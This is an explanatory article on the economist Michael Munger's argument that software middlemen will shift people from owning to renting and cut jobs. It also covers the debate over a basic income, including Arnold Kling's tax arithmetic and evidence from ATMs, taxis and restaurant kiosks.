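# Michael Munger on AI, automation and the future of employment

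## Software as a middleman: the idea behind Tomorrow 3.0, 2014–2018

Michael Munger is an American political economist at Duke University. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that software can do what human middlemen used to do, which is to bring buyers and sellers together for a fee. He thinks this change will alter what people own, put many of them out of work and leave governments needing to pay some form of basic income. Munger supports free markets and expects them to create new work eventually, but he thinks the years in between will be hard. He set out the argument at length in his book *Tomorrow 3.0* (Cambridge University Press, 2018).

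Munger earned his doctorate at Washington University in St. Louis in 1984 and then worked as a staff economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, according to the profile accompanying The Soul of Enterprise's *Episode #190*, a podcast interview about the book. He taught at Dartmouth, Texas and North Carolina before moving in 1997 to Duke, where he chaired the political science department for ten years and later ran the programme in philosophy, politics and economics. Douglass North, who later won a Nobel Prize, sat on his dissertation committee. In a chapter of the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Forever Contemporary* (2016), Munger recalls answering a question from North at the defence by covering the board with equations. North stopped him and said the answer was just two words, "transaction costs".

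The book grew out of a July 2014 conversation about Uber and Airbnb on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. Makings (2014) transcribed the core of it in *The sharing economy*. Munger thought the new companies mattered because they made deals easier to arrange and put idle cars and rooms to use. He regarded their fight with licensed taxi firms as ordinary friction. He also spoke of "collateral damage", meaning people who had invested in good faith in assets that politicians had promised to protect. Workers had become a larger concern for him by the time of the book.

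### The cost of making a deal

The theory starts with Ronald Coase, a British economist who travelled to the United States in the early 1930s and interviewed the heads of large companies. Economists taught that prices coordinate what people do, yet inside a company workers follow a manager's orders. Coase wondered why firms exist if markets work so well, and why the economy is not one big firm if firms work so well. His answer, in a 1937 paper, was that using the market is expensive. A manager who buys from outside has to find a supplier, agree terms and make sure the goods arrive. So a firm grows until organising one more task in-house costs as much as buying it from outside. Business schools call this choice the "make or buy" decision.

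Munger similarly asks why households own things they could rent, and he gives Coase's answer. Owning a ladder means paying for it and storing it, but renting one means finding somebody who has a ladder, agreeing on a price, fetching it and returning it, so most people prefer to own one.

Economists usually define transaction costs as the costs of arranging an exchange, as distinct from the cost of producing the thing exchanged. Munger is uneasy with that distinction. In the 2016 chapter he points out that Coase never defined the term tightly, and he suggests that once people pay for the use of a thing rather than for the thing itself, all costs are in a way transaction costs. This is reasonable from the customer's side, since ten dollars' worth of inconvenience is as bad as a price ten dollars higher. But a term that covers every cost cannot explain why people rent cars and buy forks, so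 the explanation has to come from Munger's division of transaction costs into three kinds.

He calls them triangulation, transfer and trust. Triangulation means the two parties finding each other and agreeing on terms. Transfer covers payment and delivery. Trust is the confidence that the other side will do what it promised, without a lawsuit. A deal that would benefit both parties can fail if any one of the three is missing.

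Munger (2021), in *The Sharing Economy*, a follow-up to the 2018 book, discusses two cases a century apart. The first is the Sears catalogue. In 1920 a family in a small town in southern Illinois could buy little beyond what the dry goods store stocked. Twice a year, a catalogue of some 800 pages arrived by post. As early as 1897 it had listed more than 70,000 products, many of which the family had not known existed, and this solved the problem of triangulation. For transfer, Sears arranged delivery and lent money to customers who were seasonally short of cash, while paying the manufacturer up front. For trust, it refunded goods that arrived broken or did not work. Other companies made much of the merchandise, and on Munger's reading Sears was selling them space in a paper bazaar.

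Uber, which began its full commercial service in San Francisco in 2010, deals with the same three problems by phone. The app locates the passenger and a nearby driver. It gives the driver the route and charges the passenger's card, so nobody handles money. Passengers see ratings from earlier passengers, and the company holds the driver's name, registration and financial details. Critics reply that Uber was cheap because it dodged the rules and taxes that bound taxis. Munger accepts that this is probably part of the reason. He adds that many of those rules protected taxi firms more than passengers, and that the ability to arrange the ride would be worth money even without that advantage.

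### A middleman who need not be a person

Munger argues that middlemen sell a real service, the reduction of transaction costs, although people tend to regard them as parasites because they buy things and resell them for more without improving them. In his example, Amelia owns a widget and would sell it for anything over £40, and Cassie would pay up to £70. A trade would give them £30 of benefit to share, but finding each other, shipping and paying would cost £50 in total. If they split that cost evenly, Amelia needs at least £65 and Cassie can offer at most £45, so they never trade and probably never think of it.

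Now Coda devises a system that cuts the £50 to £10, and charges £5 for using it. Cassie pays £60, which is £10 less than the widget is worth to her. Out of the £60, Amelia covers the remaining £10 of costs and Coda's fee and keeps £45, which is £5 more than she needed, so all three gain. Coda could have charged up to £20 before the trade stopped being worthwhile, so competition from a rival must be keeping the fee at £5.

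Coda doesn't have to be human for the sum to work, and the rest of Munger's argument depends on this. In the first chapter of the book, which a Moscow journal published in Russian as *Завтрашний день 3.0* (2019), he calls software the robot of exchange, because programs now automate deals as machines replaced manual work in production. Software also makes possible deals that no human broker would take on. A person who spent half an hour arranging the loan of a food mixer would want more for that time than the loan was worth. Munger notes in the 2021 book that software that can clear 10,000 transactions a day can clear a million almost as cheaply.

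Those small deals matter because so much property sits idle. A hotel has to charge enough to cover its mortgage, maintenance and staff, but a householder who is away for a week has already paid those bills and profits at any price above the cost of cleaning up. The empty flat earned nothing until somebody could arrange the let cheaply.

Middlemen are as old as bazaars, but Munger sees a recent change, for which he has given more than one date. In the Soul of Enterprise interview, he traces its start to about 1997 and eBay, which sold access to things that already existed. In the first chapter of the book, he emphasizes a later combination of the internet, smartphones and apps. The internet made communication very cheap and let people launch a service without asking permission, which Munger calls permissionless innovation. Smartphones let people carry the internet with them, and their apps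 supplied the matching, payment and ratings. As poorer countries came online, the pool of possible traders grew, by his figures, from two billion people to seven billion. Munger resists the idea that this is just better communication, which he compares in the 2016 chapter to crediting electricity for the personal computer.

Munger takes up a prediction by the Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2011 that software was eating the world and that software companies would overturn one established industry after another within about ten years. In Munger's economic interpretation, software destroys paid work by making many things that people used to do for pay nearly free, and it creates trade by doing things that nobody did before because the transaction costs were too high. Munger also thinks the alarm is old. He writes that an Andreessen of the Industrial Revolution would have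 warned, correctly, that the division of labour was eating the world.

### The power drill

Munger's favourite example is the power drill. In 2016 he cited an estimate that Americans owned 80 million of them, and a claim that the typical drill ran for less than 20 minutes in its whole life. Critics had already objected that if renting drills made sense, people would be doing it. Munger concedes the point for existing ways of doing business, but argues that the customer wants a hole in the wall, and that owning a drill has only been the cheapest way to be sure of getting one.

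*Tomorrow 3.0* opens with a man who is assembling furniture and requests a drill through his phone. A driver leaves one in a locker near his home. He uses it and puts it back, and another passing car picks it up. The rental costs $2.50 and takes less than a minute of his attention.

Renting is the better choice when the rental price plus the transaction cost of each use is less than the cost of owning divided by the number of uses. For example, if a drill costs $80 to buy and store over its life and its owner uses it ten times, owning costs $8 a use. Apart from Munger's $2.50, the figures here are invented for illustration.

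| Cost per use | Before the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Transaction cost (time, travel, worry) | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Renting, in total | $22.50 | $3.50 |
| Owning | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Cheaper choice | Own | Rent |

Even with the same drill at the same price, renting becomes a better choice than buying once the transaction cost drops below $5.50. How many people switch depends on how often they drill. Renting makes sense for up to three uses at the old transaction cost and up to 22 at the new one. A carpenter, who would use a drill more often than that, would still own one.

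The effect on manufacturers is severe. A hundred households that use a drill ten times each buy a hundred drills. If they rent sturdier drills that last 250 uses each, they need only four. Munger expects the same pattern across durable goods, with manufacturers making far fewer products but building them better, to last through heavy use. In the 2021 book he writes that the number of jobs making products "will plummet". Retail jobs would be at risk too, although Munger's sentence is about production. Deliveries, repairs and rentals to people who never owned a drill would replace some of the lost work, but nothing in the example guarantees that they would employ as many people.

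The weak point is the $2.50, which has to cover wear on the drill and two journeys that an app does not make free. If delivery adds $6, renting costs $9.50 a use and the household goes back to owning. Munger addresses this in his scenario by having Uber run driverless cars. When he returned to EconTalk in October 2018, he said that Uber was really a delivery company and that its competition with Amazon would shape much of the economy, since Uber is equipped to deliver rentals and Amazon to deliver things people keep; The Waiter's Pad (2018) recorded the remarks. In the 2021 book, he was still writing that Uber might "one day" deliver power tools.

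Elsewhere he is more careful about which goods suit the model. Forks, for example, are too cheap to be worth renting. The promising goods are expensive, idle most of the time and hard to share under present arrangements. Cars and homes fit that description best, and they are also the two markets where platforms, the software services that act as middlemen, had already succeeded.

### A third revolution and a nation of renters

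Munger nevertheless ranks the change with the two largest in economic history. The Neolithic revolution gave people settled farming and cities, where they could specialise and defend themselves together. The Industrial Revolution brought the factory and better transport, which extended cooperation far beyond the city and filled homes with cheap goods. Both increased the number of strangers a person could usefully deal with, and Munger thinks software does so again. He argued in 2016 that the earlier revolutions brought many new goods and skills, while this one causes disruption by using existing ones more intensively. He wrote in 2021 that the first two made life worse "at least at first and for some people", and he expects the same of the third.

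This is a large forecast to base on taxis and spare rooms. Munger's best evidence that habits of ownership can shift comes from English housing. About a quarter of people in England owned their homes in 1920, and since the late 1970s the share has been around two-thirds. He attributes the rise largely to easier mortgages and higher incomes. The example shows that the choice between renting and owning responds to costs and institutions, but the English moved towards owning, which is the opposite of the shift he forecasts.

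Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed *Tomorrow 3.0* for Econlib in 2018, quotes Munger's prediction that by the end of the century ownership will seem quaint, and that very few people under thirty will have driving licences, "Or jobs." Kling worries about what would happen if corporations came to hold most of the houses and cars. Households might own shares in those corporations, but that is a remote kind of ownership. He asks whether citizens who rent everything would guard their liberty as closely as owners do, and whether they would depend too much on whoever could refuse them shelter or transport. He is cautiously hopeful, because people have relied more and more on strangers for thousands of years without losing their freedom, and he expects competing private institutions to develop most of the new rules that a society of renters would need.

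Munger comes closest to replying in the 2021 book, where he writes that private ownership is here to stay because somebody has to look after each drill and decide what happens in cases a contract doesn't cover. That does little for Kling's renter, who usually won't be the owner. Munger is more worried than Kling was about the power of platforms. Customers trust Amazon or Airbnb because of their accumulated reviews, and a newcomer needs customers to get reviews and reviews to get customers. The rival Coda who was supposed to hold down the fee may therefore never get started. Munger wants regulators to limit the platforms' power, above all their political power, but not to break them up, because their size makes them useful. This is a bigger role for the state than Kling had hoped would be necessary.

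## Jobs, work and the case for a basic income, 2017–2018

The transaction costs that lead households to own drills also lead firms to keep permanent staff. If software makes it cheap to hire help by the task, some employers will stop offering the permanent jobs that many people have built their lives around.

Munger starts by separating jobs from work. Work is any activity that produces something of use, including raising children or mending a neighbour's fence. A job is a lasting position with an employer that provides a wage and often health insurance, status and company. "Jobs are overrated", he told Russ Roberts towards the end of EconTalk's *Michael Munger on the Basic Income Guarantee* (2017). In its summary, Econlib (2017) wrote that Roberts seemed to agree, and took the remark to be about identity. When asked what they do, people name their job, though they could mention their children,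 their garden or the animal shelter where they volunteer. One reader replied that under a basic income, people would answer that they drink beer and play video games.

Munger also thinks counting jobs is the wrong way to judge an economy. In a passage recorded in the notes to The Soul of Enterprise interview, he writes that an economy's purpose is to create consumer surplus. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price, such as Cassie's £10 gain on the widget. By this standard labour is a cost, and a town that gets the same goods with half the labour is better off. But consumer surplus goes only to people with money to spend, and most adults get that money from a job.

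### Two hundred years of jobs

Munger said on the *Free Thoughts* podcast in May 2018 that "we've only had jobs for about 200 years." Before that, he said, people patched together a living from several sources, and nobody thought of one employer as the way to do it.

As a claim about wages, this dating is off by centuries. The English Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold pay at its level before the Black Death, and the Statute of Artificers of 1563 required employers in many trades to hire for at least a year. Young farm servants commonly lived with their employers on annual contracts.

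The claim works better if it is about dependence on wages. Industrialisation left far more households relying on wages earned away from home, with no land or home craft to fall back on. Munger was closer to this in 2021, when he dated the "commodification of labour" to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Employer health insurance is even more recent, having spread in the United States during the Second World War, when wage controls pushed firms to compete for workers with benefits. Getting a wage, insurance and an identity from one job is therefore recent, and people have lived without it. But many of them were very poor, and they often had some access to land, which a tenant in a modern city does not.

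Munger's modern patchwork would rely on software. He imagines somebody who makes pickles or cheese in a flat, sells them through a website and has Uber deliver them across a large city, which can have enough buyers for even an unusual product. The same person could also rent out a drill. In an earlier article for *The Independent Review*, Munger had argued that the sharing economy would make almost every product a possible source of rental income.

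Renting out a drill would not provide much of a living. At Munger's price of $2.50, a drill rented three times a day would bring in about $2,700 a year before the costs of wear and delivery. Not everyone could do it, because most of the households sharing a few drills would have none to rent out.

### The film crew

His more persuasive model is the Hollywood film crew. By Munger's count, a film needs about 170 specialisms, and no company could afford to keep all those people on its payroll between productions, so a producer hires each of them for one film. They arrive on the first day knowing how their tasks fit together, like baseball players who each know their position. After about six months they go home and add the new experience and evaluations to their LinkedIn pages. The next film may be six or nine months away. Munger calls these "pretty good jobs" if the worker has a specialised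 skill that sells.

That condition excludes a lot of people. A lighting technician can go nine months without work if producers pay well for a skill that few others have, but a driver who competes with everybody who owns a car can't. Hollywood crews also have strong unions, which negotiate minimum rates and run health plans jointly with employers. Collective bargaining produced these plans decades before LinkedIn existed, and members qualify by the hours they work across productions. Munger doesn't mention the unions in the interview, but their plans support one part of his case by showing that insurance can follow a worker from one employer to the next.

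Munger wants to separate health insurance from employment more than any other part of the job. *Tomorrow 3.0* compares a twentieth-century career at one company to villeinage, the medieval English system under which serfs could not leave the land without their lord's permission. An American who stays in a job for fear of losing medical cover is in a milder version of that position. Munger mentions single-payer health care, in which the state insures everybody, as one possible replacement, but does not commit to it.

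Munger also thinks the source of status can change. People his age show off houses and cars, he says, while younger people post pictures of themselves hang-gliding in Nepal. This is evidence about possessions, and does not by itself show that people will stop ranking one another by occupation. Munger observes that a guest at a Washington party who admits to having no job will soon be standing alone.

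Munger offers least on community and meaning. In a passage of the book that Kling quotes in the Econlib review, Munger writes that people need an identity more than they need a job, and that they "will be obliged to find new meaning in their lives", but he does not say where to find it. On the podcast he granted that plenty of people hate their jobs and would happily stop working, then asked what could replace the job as a source of both income and meaning.

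Later research gives him some support. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a Brookings paper, argues that the link between work and meaning is much less clear than people suppose, and that it varies widely among workers and over time. It adds that the choice between a basic income and a guaranteed job depends heavily on policymakers' often unstated assumptions about that link. The economists Korinek and Juelfs note that people with a basic income could still work for the structure and purpose. They see a case for encouraging work if it also produces friendships or political stability, or if people underestimate how much it does for them. But they suspect that in the long run society would do better to provide these things in other ways.

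### Can cheap goods replace a full wage?

Munger's optimistic view depends on falling prices. He cites John Maynard Keynes as saying that a two-day working week would probably be enough if prices kept falling, and says Keynes was right. Computers and cars of a given quality have become cheaper, and Facebook and Twitter are free to use. In a 1930 essay, Keynes actually predicted a fifteen-hour week within a century, as living standards rose. Incomes in rich countries have since grown about as much as he expected, but people used most of the gain to buy more goods and services, and working hours fell far less than he predicted.

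Whether people *could* live on less paid work depends on how many hours they need to work to cover their living costs. That number is the cost of living minus any basic income, all divided by the hourly wage. The figures below are invented for illustration and ignore tax.

| Situation | Cost of living | Basic income | Hourly wage | Hours needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40,000 | $0 | $20 | 2,000 |
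| Prices halve | $20,000 | $0 | $20 | 1,000 |
| Prices and wages both halve | $20,000 | $0 | $10 | 2,000 |
| The same, with a basic income | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10 | 1,000 |

Falling prices allow a shorter working week only if wages fall by less than prices do. Munger's two-day week comes to about 800 hours a year, which would require the cost of living to drop by 60% with no cut in hourly pay. In 2021 he called the likely effect on real wages (what wages can buy) "ambiguous, but unsettling", so he does not claim to know which row of the table people will be in.

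It also matters which prices fall. If housing and medical care take half of the $40,000 and do not get cheaper, halving the price of everything else lowers the cost of living only to $30,000, and the person still has to work 1,500 hours. Apps have done little to lower either cost. In 2018 Munger said that health care is very expensive and that people cannot rent it.

Munger conceded to the pessimists that the formula fails completely for someone nobody will hire, because it doesn't matter how cheap things get "if you don't have a job at all". He added that many people had put everything they had into traditional jobs and would not be able to take advantage of the new economy.

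### The case for a basic income

A basic income guarantee is a regular cash payment from the state to every adult, whether or not they work. Munger supported the idea before his conversation with Roberts about Uber. In *Basic Income Is Not an Obligation*, Munger (2012) distinguished libertarian destinations from libertarian directions. A truly libertarian state could have a basic income only if voluntary donations funded it. But he thought a basic income would be a step in the right direction from the existing welfare system, because it would transfer money more efficiently and with less coercion.

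In a 2015 article, Munger gave a basic income "one and one-half cheers". He argued that it could replace existing subsidies, transfers and in-kind aid, cost taxpayers less and still put more money in recipients' hands. The plan also meant abolishing the minimum wage and rent subsidies.

In the 2017 episode, Munger still argued for a basic income mainly on grounds of efficiency and transparency, according to Econlib. A listener's blog post, *thinking big* (2017), reports his argument that the United States already has an inefficient basic income, paid out through food stamps, public housing and several other programmes, and could merge them into one payment of $15,000 a year. By its account, cash would let recipients buy what they need most, and a single payment would let taxpayers see the total cost.

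A single payment could also remove a trap that the philosopher Matt Zwolinski described in Cato Unbound, an online journal of debate. Each American welfare programme reduces its benefits as the recipient's income rises, and the reductions add up. Suppose a woman earns an extra $100 and loses $30 of food aid, $30 of housing aid and $25 of a tax credit, then pays $15 in tax. She keeps none of the extra $100, although no single programme cut her benefits by more than $30.

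The second argument is that some people will lose their livelihoods through no fault of their own. Munger's example in 2017 was drivers replaced by self-driving cars. The publisher's description of his 2018 book calls a basic income a required consequence of the revolution in transaction costs. Munger was less definite when he told *Free Thoughts* that the substitute for jobs might be a basic income or "something else". The introduction to Reason's *Will the Future Have No Work or Just Less Work?*, another interview about the book, refers only to a "possible need".

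These two arguments support different programmes. The efficiency argument would hold even if software never destroyed a job, and the programme it supports is meant to cost no more than the present system. The displacement argument depends on a forecast, and if the forecast is right, the state will have to support many more people than it does now. The blog post compares the method of payment to the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages through the tax system. That credit pays nothing to people with no earnings, so a displaced driver would need a version without the work requirement.

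### Roberts, Kling and the arithmetic

Roberts was not persuaded, and Econlib described the conversation as heated. The two disagreed about whether a basic income would make government larger or smaller, and about whose willingness to work it would reduce most. A $15,000 grant could tempt a low-paid worker to quit, since it might replace most of their wage. The grant would hardly matter to a surgeon, who would care more about the higher tax rate that paid for it.

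Arnold Kling found the episode frustrating. In *Mike Munger and Russ Roberts on the Basic Income Grant*, he insisted that the grant makes sense only alongside the tax that goes with it. With a flat tax, a person's net payment from the state is the grant minus the tax rate times earnings. The break-even income, where the grant equals the tax, is therefore the grant divided by the tax rate. A $20,000 grant with a 20% tax breaks even at $100,000. Kling thought that too high and preferred a $10,000 grant with a 25% tax, which breaks even at $40,000.

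| Earnings | Net payment: $20,000 grant, 20% tax | Net payment: $10,000 grant, 25% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $80,000 | $4,000 | −$10,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | −$15,000 |
| $120,000 | −$4,000 | −$20,000 |

Roberts had said that he preferred a negative income tax, under which the state tops up incomes below a threshold. Kling replied that this is the same thing as a basic income. If the state pays 20 cents for every dollar that earnings fall below $100,000, somebody earning $80,000 receives $4,000, as in the table. Munger's 2015 article had proposed delivering the basic income through a negative income tax. The remaining difference is timing, since a monthly payment reaches people as soon as they lose their jobs, while an annual tax settlement could leave them waiting for months.

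Kling agreed with Munger about the faults of the present system. Roberts had played down its work disincentives, and Kling answered that even if each programme withdraws its help gradually, the combined withdrawals can take 100% or more of an extra dollar earned. Kling also asked how the grant should treat families. If every adult gets $10,000, a couple with two children might receive $20,000 or $40,000, depending on whether children count. EconTalk's description of the plan mentions only adults.

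Other economists doubted that the efficiency argument justifies a universal payment. David Henderson, writing for Econlib, accepted that poor people are better off with cash than with goods of the same cost, but pointed out that this doesn't justify sending cash to everybody. Robert Whaples, who replied to Munger in the same 2015 symposium, raised historical, economic and moral objections to the idea, and added that large policy changes have unknown and often irreversible consequences.

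Munger's promised savings also depend on the old programmes staying closed. Readers of Kling's post asked what would happen to a man who gambled away his grant and could not pay the rent. They expected the state to step in, which would make the basic income one more programme on top of the rest. Health care makes this more likely. Readers who had heard the episode recalled that Munger's plan left it out. If so, somebody who lost a job with medical cover would still need insurance.

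### Who pays when jobs disappear

The United States had about 250 million adults in 2017, so paying each of them $15,000 would have cost about $3.75 trillion, close to the entire federal budget. The net cost would have been lower, because most people would return some or all of the grant in tax. Under Kling's formula, which is a better test, the tax covers the grants only if average taxable income per adult is at least equal to the break-even income, and it pays for anything else only if average income is higher.

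Under Kling's preferred scheme, if the average adult has an income of $60,000, the tax raises $15,000 per adult. The grant takes $10,000 of that, leaving $5,000 for defence, courts, pensions and everything else. If average income falls by a third, the tax raises only enough to pay for the grant. A basic income meant for a world without jobs would therefore run short of money as jobs disappeared, unless profits replaced the lost wages and the state managed to tax them. Cheaper goods would also help, since a smaller grant would then be enough to live on.

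Aaron Powell, one of the hosts of *Free Thoughts*, suggested to Munger in 2018 that the modern state might fall into a spiral of debt as fewer people earned and more claimed benefits. Munger replied that states would act to avoid collapse, but he agreed that the problem was real and suggested it was somewhat worse than Powell had described. He said governments already struggled to tax Airbnb lets, and if neighbours shared tools through a free lending library, no money would change hands, so there would be nothing to tax. He asked where else revenue would come from but did not name a source.

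Munger has not withdrawn the proposal since. In a 2019 conference talk, released by the Mercatus Center as *Michael Munger on the Future of the Sharing Economy*, he considered what role a basic income could play in the next economic revolution. The closing chapter of his 2021 book leaves the proposal out. He writes there that "the current system of jobs is not going to survive" and that policy should ease the transition and, if anything, speed it up, but he mostly proposes removing restrictions on new kinds of business. That April, however, in an interview released by the American Monetary Association (2021), he explained why he favoured a universal basic income and discussed it alongside a $15 minimum wage.

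## Who loses, and why Munger expects markets to adapt, 2018–2021

Munger writes that the present system of jobs will not survive. On *Free Thoughts* in 2018, he discussed taxi drivers, fast-food cashiers, accountants and physicians. He expects software to take work from all of them, but in different ways.

### Taxis, tills and clinics

Munger concluded that the traditional taxi was "doomed" because taxi drivers compete with people who have already paid for a car. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a taxi costs $120 a day to own, insure and license, and makes 20 trips. Each trip has to bring in $6 for those fixed costs and perhaps $4 for fuel and wear before the driver earns anything. A commuter with an empty seat and ten spare minutes has to cover only the $4. At a fare of $8, the commuter makes $4 and the taxi loses $2.

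The commuter's advantage depends on having bought the car for another purpose. Someone who buys a car to drive for Uber all day has to recover its full cost too, and saves only on the taxi licence.

Fixed fares are a second handicap for taxis. On a wet Saturday night, passengers pay the usual fare but wait a long time, and nobody earns anything from the wait. Uber raises the fare instead, which pays drivers more and brings out more cars. The blogger behind Trotsky's Children, a former cab driver who reviewed *Tomorrow 3.0*, agrees that a cabbie on a fixed fare had no reason to sit in Broadway traffic.

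In his 2021 book, Munger reported that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs had fallen from more than 250,000 in 2010 to 180,000 in May 2015. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes its May counts from a survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, including Uber's drivers. Over the same decade, the Census Bureau's count of self-employed people in taxi and limousine services grew severalfold. More people were driving passengers for money but fewer of them had an employer, which fits Munger's forecast of fewer jobs but more work.

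The cashier's case is simpler. A customer reads the name of a dish aloud from a board, and the cashier finds it on the till and presses it. Munger pointed out that the restaurant only has to turn the till around, and the customer will press the button for free. He said that "hundreds and hundreds" of people were losing fast-food jobs, and blamed Seattle's decision to raise its minimum wage above $13 an hour.

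The evidence on Seattle's minimum wage is mixed. Economists at the University of Washington estimated in 2017 that the rise to $13 had cut hours in low-wage jobs by about 9%, but their data left out businesses with several sites, including many chains. A Berkeley team studying the city's restaurants found no job losses. By 2021 Munger accepted that there were "legitimate questions" about how much minimum wages had affected employment in the 2000s.

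Expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a particular case, threaten physicians and accountants. Munger thinks a physician's assistant with such a program is probably better than a doctor at diagnosing many minor complaints. The software lets a lower-paid person do a higher-paid person's work, so the assistant may gain what the doctor loses. Munger gave no comparable detail about accountants.

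Doctors, unlike cashiers, are also licensed. Munger accepts the reason for licensing, that patients can't easily judge the care they get. But he thinks private organisations could certify quality instead if the state allowed it, as Underwriters Laboratories did for toasters.

Munger said on EconTalk in October 2018 that software "is to service jobs as robots and automation are to production jobs," as The Waiter's Pad recorded it. A robot reduces the labour needed to make a car, and software reduces the labour needed to complete a sale or fill in a tax return, so output can grow while employment falls.

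According to Munger, American manufacturing jobs fell from about 18 million to just over 10 million in twenty years, while the value of output rose. He overstates the fall, since a 2021 review of his book, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Review of Michael Munger, The Sharing Economy*, puts the remaining jobs at about 12 million. Imports from China also account for some of the losses. Service jobs made up for the cuts in factories, but Munger worries that there may be nothing to make up for cuts in services.

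### The cash machine and the kiosk

Automation does not always shrink the occupation it affects. When one of the *Free Thoughts* hosts raised the standard example of bank tellers, Munger replied that after banks installed cash machines, the number of local branches almost doubled and employment went up.

The story comes from the economist James Bessen, who argued in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that new technology moves workers into new jobs more than it replaces them. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) gives Bessen's figures. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Bessen explains why in a passage quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. The machines cut the number of tellers an average urban branch needed from about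 21 to about 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

At 13 tellers a branch instead of 21, banks needed about 62% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. Munger's near doubling of branches would have been more than enough, but it looks too high. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counts only 18% more branches in 2017 than in 2000, though that leaves out earlier growth. Bessen also says that banks expanded partly because of deregulation, so the machines were not the only cause. The 27,000 extra tellers were a rise of about 5%, while total American employment grew by about a third over the same years.

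The gain in teller jobs did not last. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* puts the number of teller jobs at about 600,000 in 2010. By 2023 there were about 350,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number to fall by roughly another 15% within ten years. The decline had already been under way for several years when Munger told the story in 2018.

The blogger David Oks writes that cash machines did not displace tellers but iPhones did. Customers still had reasons to visit the branch after cash machines took over one task, but banking apps removed most of those reasons.

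The number of jobs that survive also depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, gives an extreme example. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs increased. Each yard then needed one-fiftieth of the labour, so sales must have grown more than fiftyfold.

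Kiosks are unlikely to do anything similar. Munger doubted that they would create jobs elsewhere in fast food, and a simple calculation supports him. If kiosks let a restaurant manage with eight workers instead of ten, sales would have to rise by 25% to keep all ten employed. If wages make up 30% of costs and the restaurant passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by about 6%, and few people will buy 25% more food because of that. An owner who bought the kiosks to offset a higher minimum wage might not cut prices at all.

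Even so, America's limited-service restaurants, the official category that covers fast food, employed more people by 2023 than before the pandemic, despite sharp staff cuts in 2020. A guest in EconoFact's *Winners and Losers from Technological Change* (2024) said that each McDonald's now employs far fewer people. Both can be true if there are more restaurants. Kiosks could also have eliminated some jobs while total employment rose, because the loss of a few hundred cashiers would not be noticeable in an industry of more than four million workers.

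### Why Munger expects new work

Munger nevertheless calls himself an optimist. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can still gain by specialising and trading with one another.
2. Whenever such gains have existed, and people have been free to design institutions to capture them, they have found a way.
3. So people who remain free to experiment will find new ways to serve one another, though nobody can say in advance what these will be.

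Economists usually defend the first premise with comparative advantage. For example, a machine might be able to draft 100 contracts or inspect 20 houses in an hour, while a person can manage only one of either. In the time it takes to inspect one house, the machine could draft five contracts, but the person could draft only one. It therefore makes sense for the person to inspect houses, even though the machine is better at both tasks, as long as machines are scarce enough for their time to matter.

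However, the person's pay cannot exceed the cost of having the machine do the same work. If a drafted contract sells for ten cents, an hour of house inspection is worth at most fifty cents. Trade still produces a gain, but one too small for anyone to live on.

The second premise is a generalisation from history, and it fits awkwardly with the rest of Munger's work. His theory of transaction costs is about beneficial trades that people failed to make, sometimes for centuries, until somebody found an easier way to arrange them. Gains that nobody has captured also leave little evidence, so a search of the past will mostly find successes.

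The conclusion is vague because Munger thinks market discoveries come from entrepreneurs trying things and customers deciding what they are good for. Twitter's founders, for example, first thought they had built a tool for status updates. Munger jokes that a professor is at least five years behind an entrepreneur. He once had what he thought was a brilliant idea for an app that compared Uber's prices with Lyft's, then learned that one had existed for five years.

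If nobody can tell beforehand which experiments will be useful, officials who must approve each one will reject some of the useful ones. This is why Munger favours permissionless innovation. In *When It Comes to Innovating, Ask for Forgiveness, Not Permission* (2017), an essay republished by the Foundation for Economic Education, he defined it as a strong presumption in favour of allowing experiments with new technologies and business platforms. In the EconTalk episode *Michael Munger on Permissionless Innovation* (2017), released later that month, he called it the most important concept in political economy.

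Munger thinks it does harm to require innovators to get permission from regulators or competitors. *Munger on Permissionless Innovation*, a post on the defence-procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his example about regulators. He said that if anyone had asked computer experts in about 1980 whether society should spend resources on personal computers, they would all have said no. Most innovations hurt competitors, so giving competitors a veto would block most innovations. The Bell telephone network, for example, refused for decades to connect any phone it had not licensed.

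In his 2021 book, Munger describes a more recent case. Flytenow, an American company, matched private pilots with passengers who wanted to share a flight. Federal regulators stopped it, and Munger blames lobbying by airlines and charter firms. A similar service, Wingly, was operating in Britain with more than 3,000 registered pilots.

Munger thinks governments protect old ways of doing business partly because taxi drivers can vote to save their jobs, while jobs that do not yet exist have no voters to defend them. In the 2018 interview with Reason, he argued that laws meant to preserve existing jobs make the disruption faster and larger. For example, a rule that makes cashiers more expensive to employ could make kiosks a better buy.

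The policy permits experiments with kiosks as well as with whatever cashiers might do next, but it does not ensure that new work arrives as quickly as old work disappears.

The losers include tenants as well as workers. In Munger's example, a flat that earns £1,500 a month from a tenant can earn £4,000 from Airbnb guests, at £200 a night for 20 nights. Landlords in Reykjavik and other cities have switched to short-term lets for this reason. Munger accepts that this is a real problem for tenants and blames restrictions on building. He may be right about the cause, but new flats would take several years to arrive, which is too late for a tenant whose lease is ending.

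### How long, for whom and at what wage

In the 2021 book, Munger compares present resistance to platforms with that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He notes that their supposed founder, Ned Ludd, was probably a myth. He invents an "Ur Ludd" who, about 8,000 years ago, broke the first planting stick to save the hunter-gatherer life. Munger thinks the Luddites and Ur Ludd were bound to fail, and that people who now try to block platforms will fail too.

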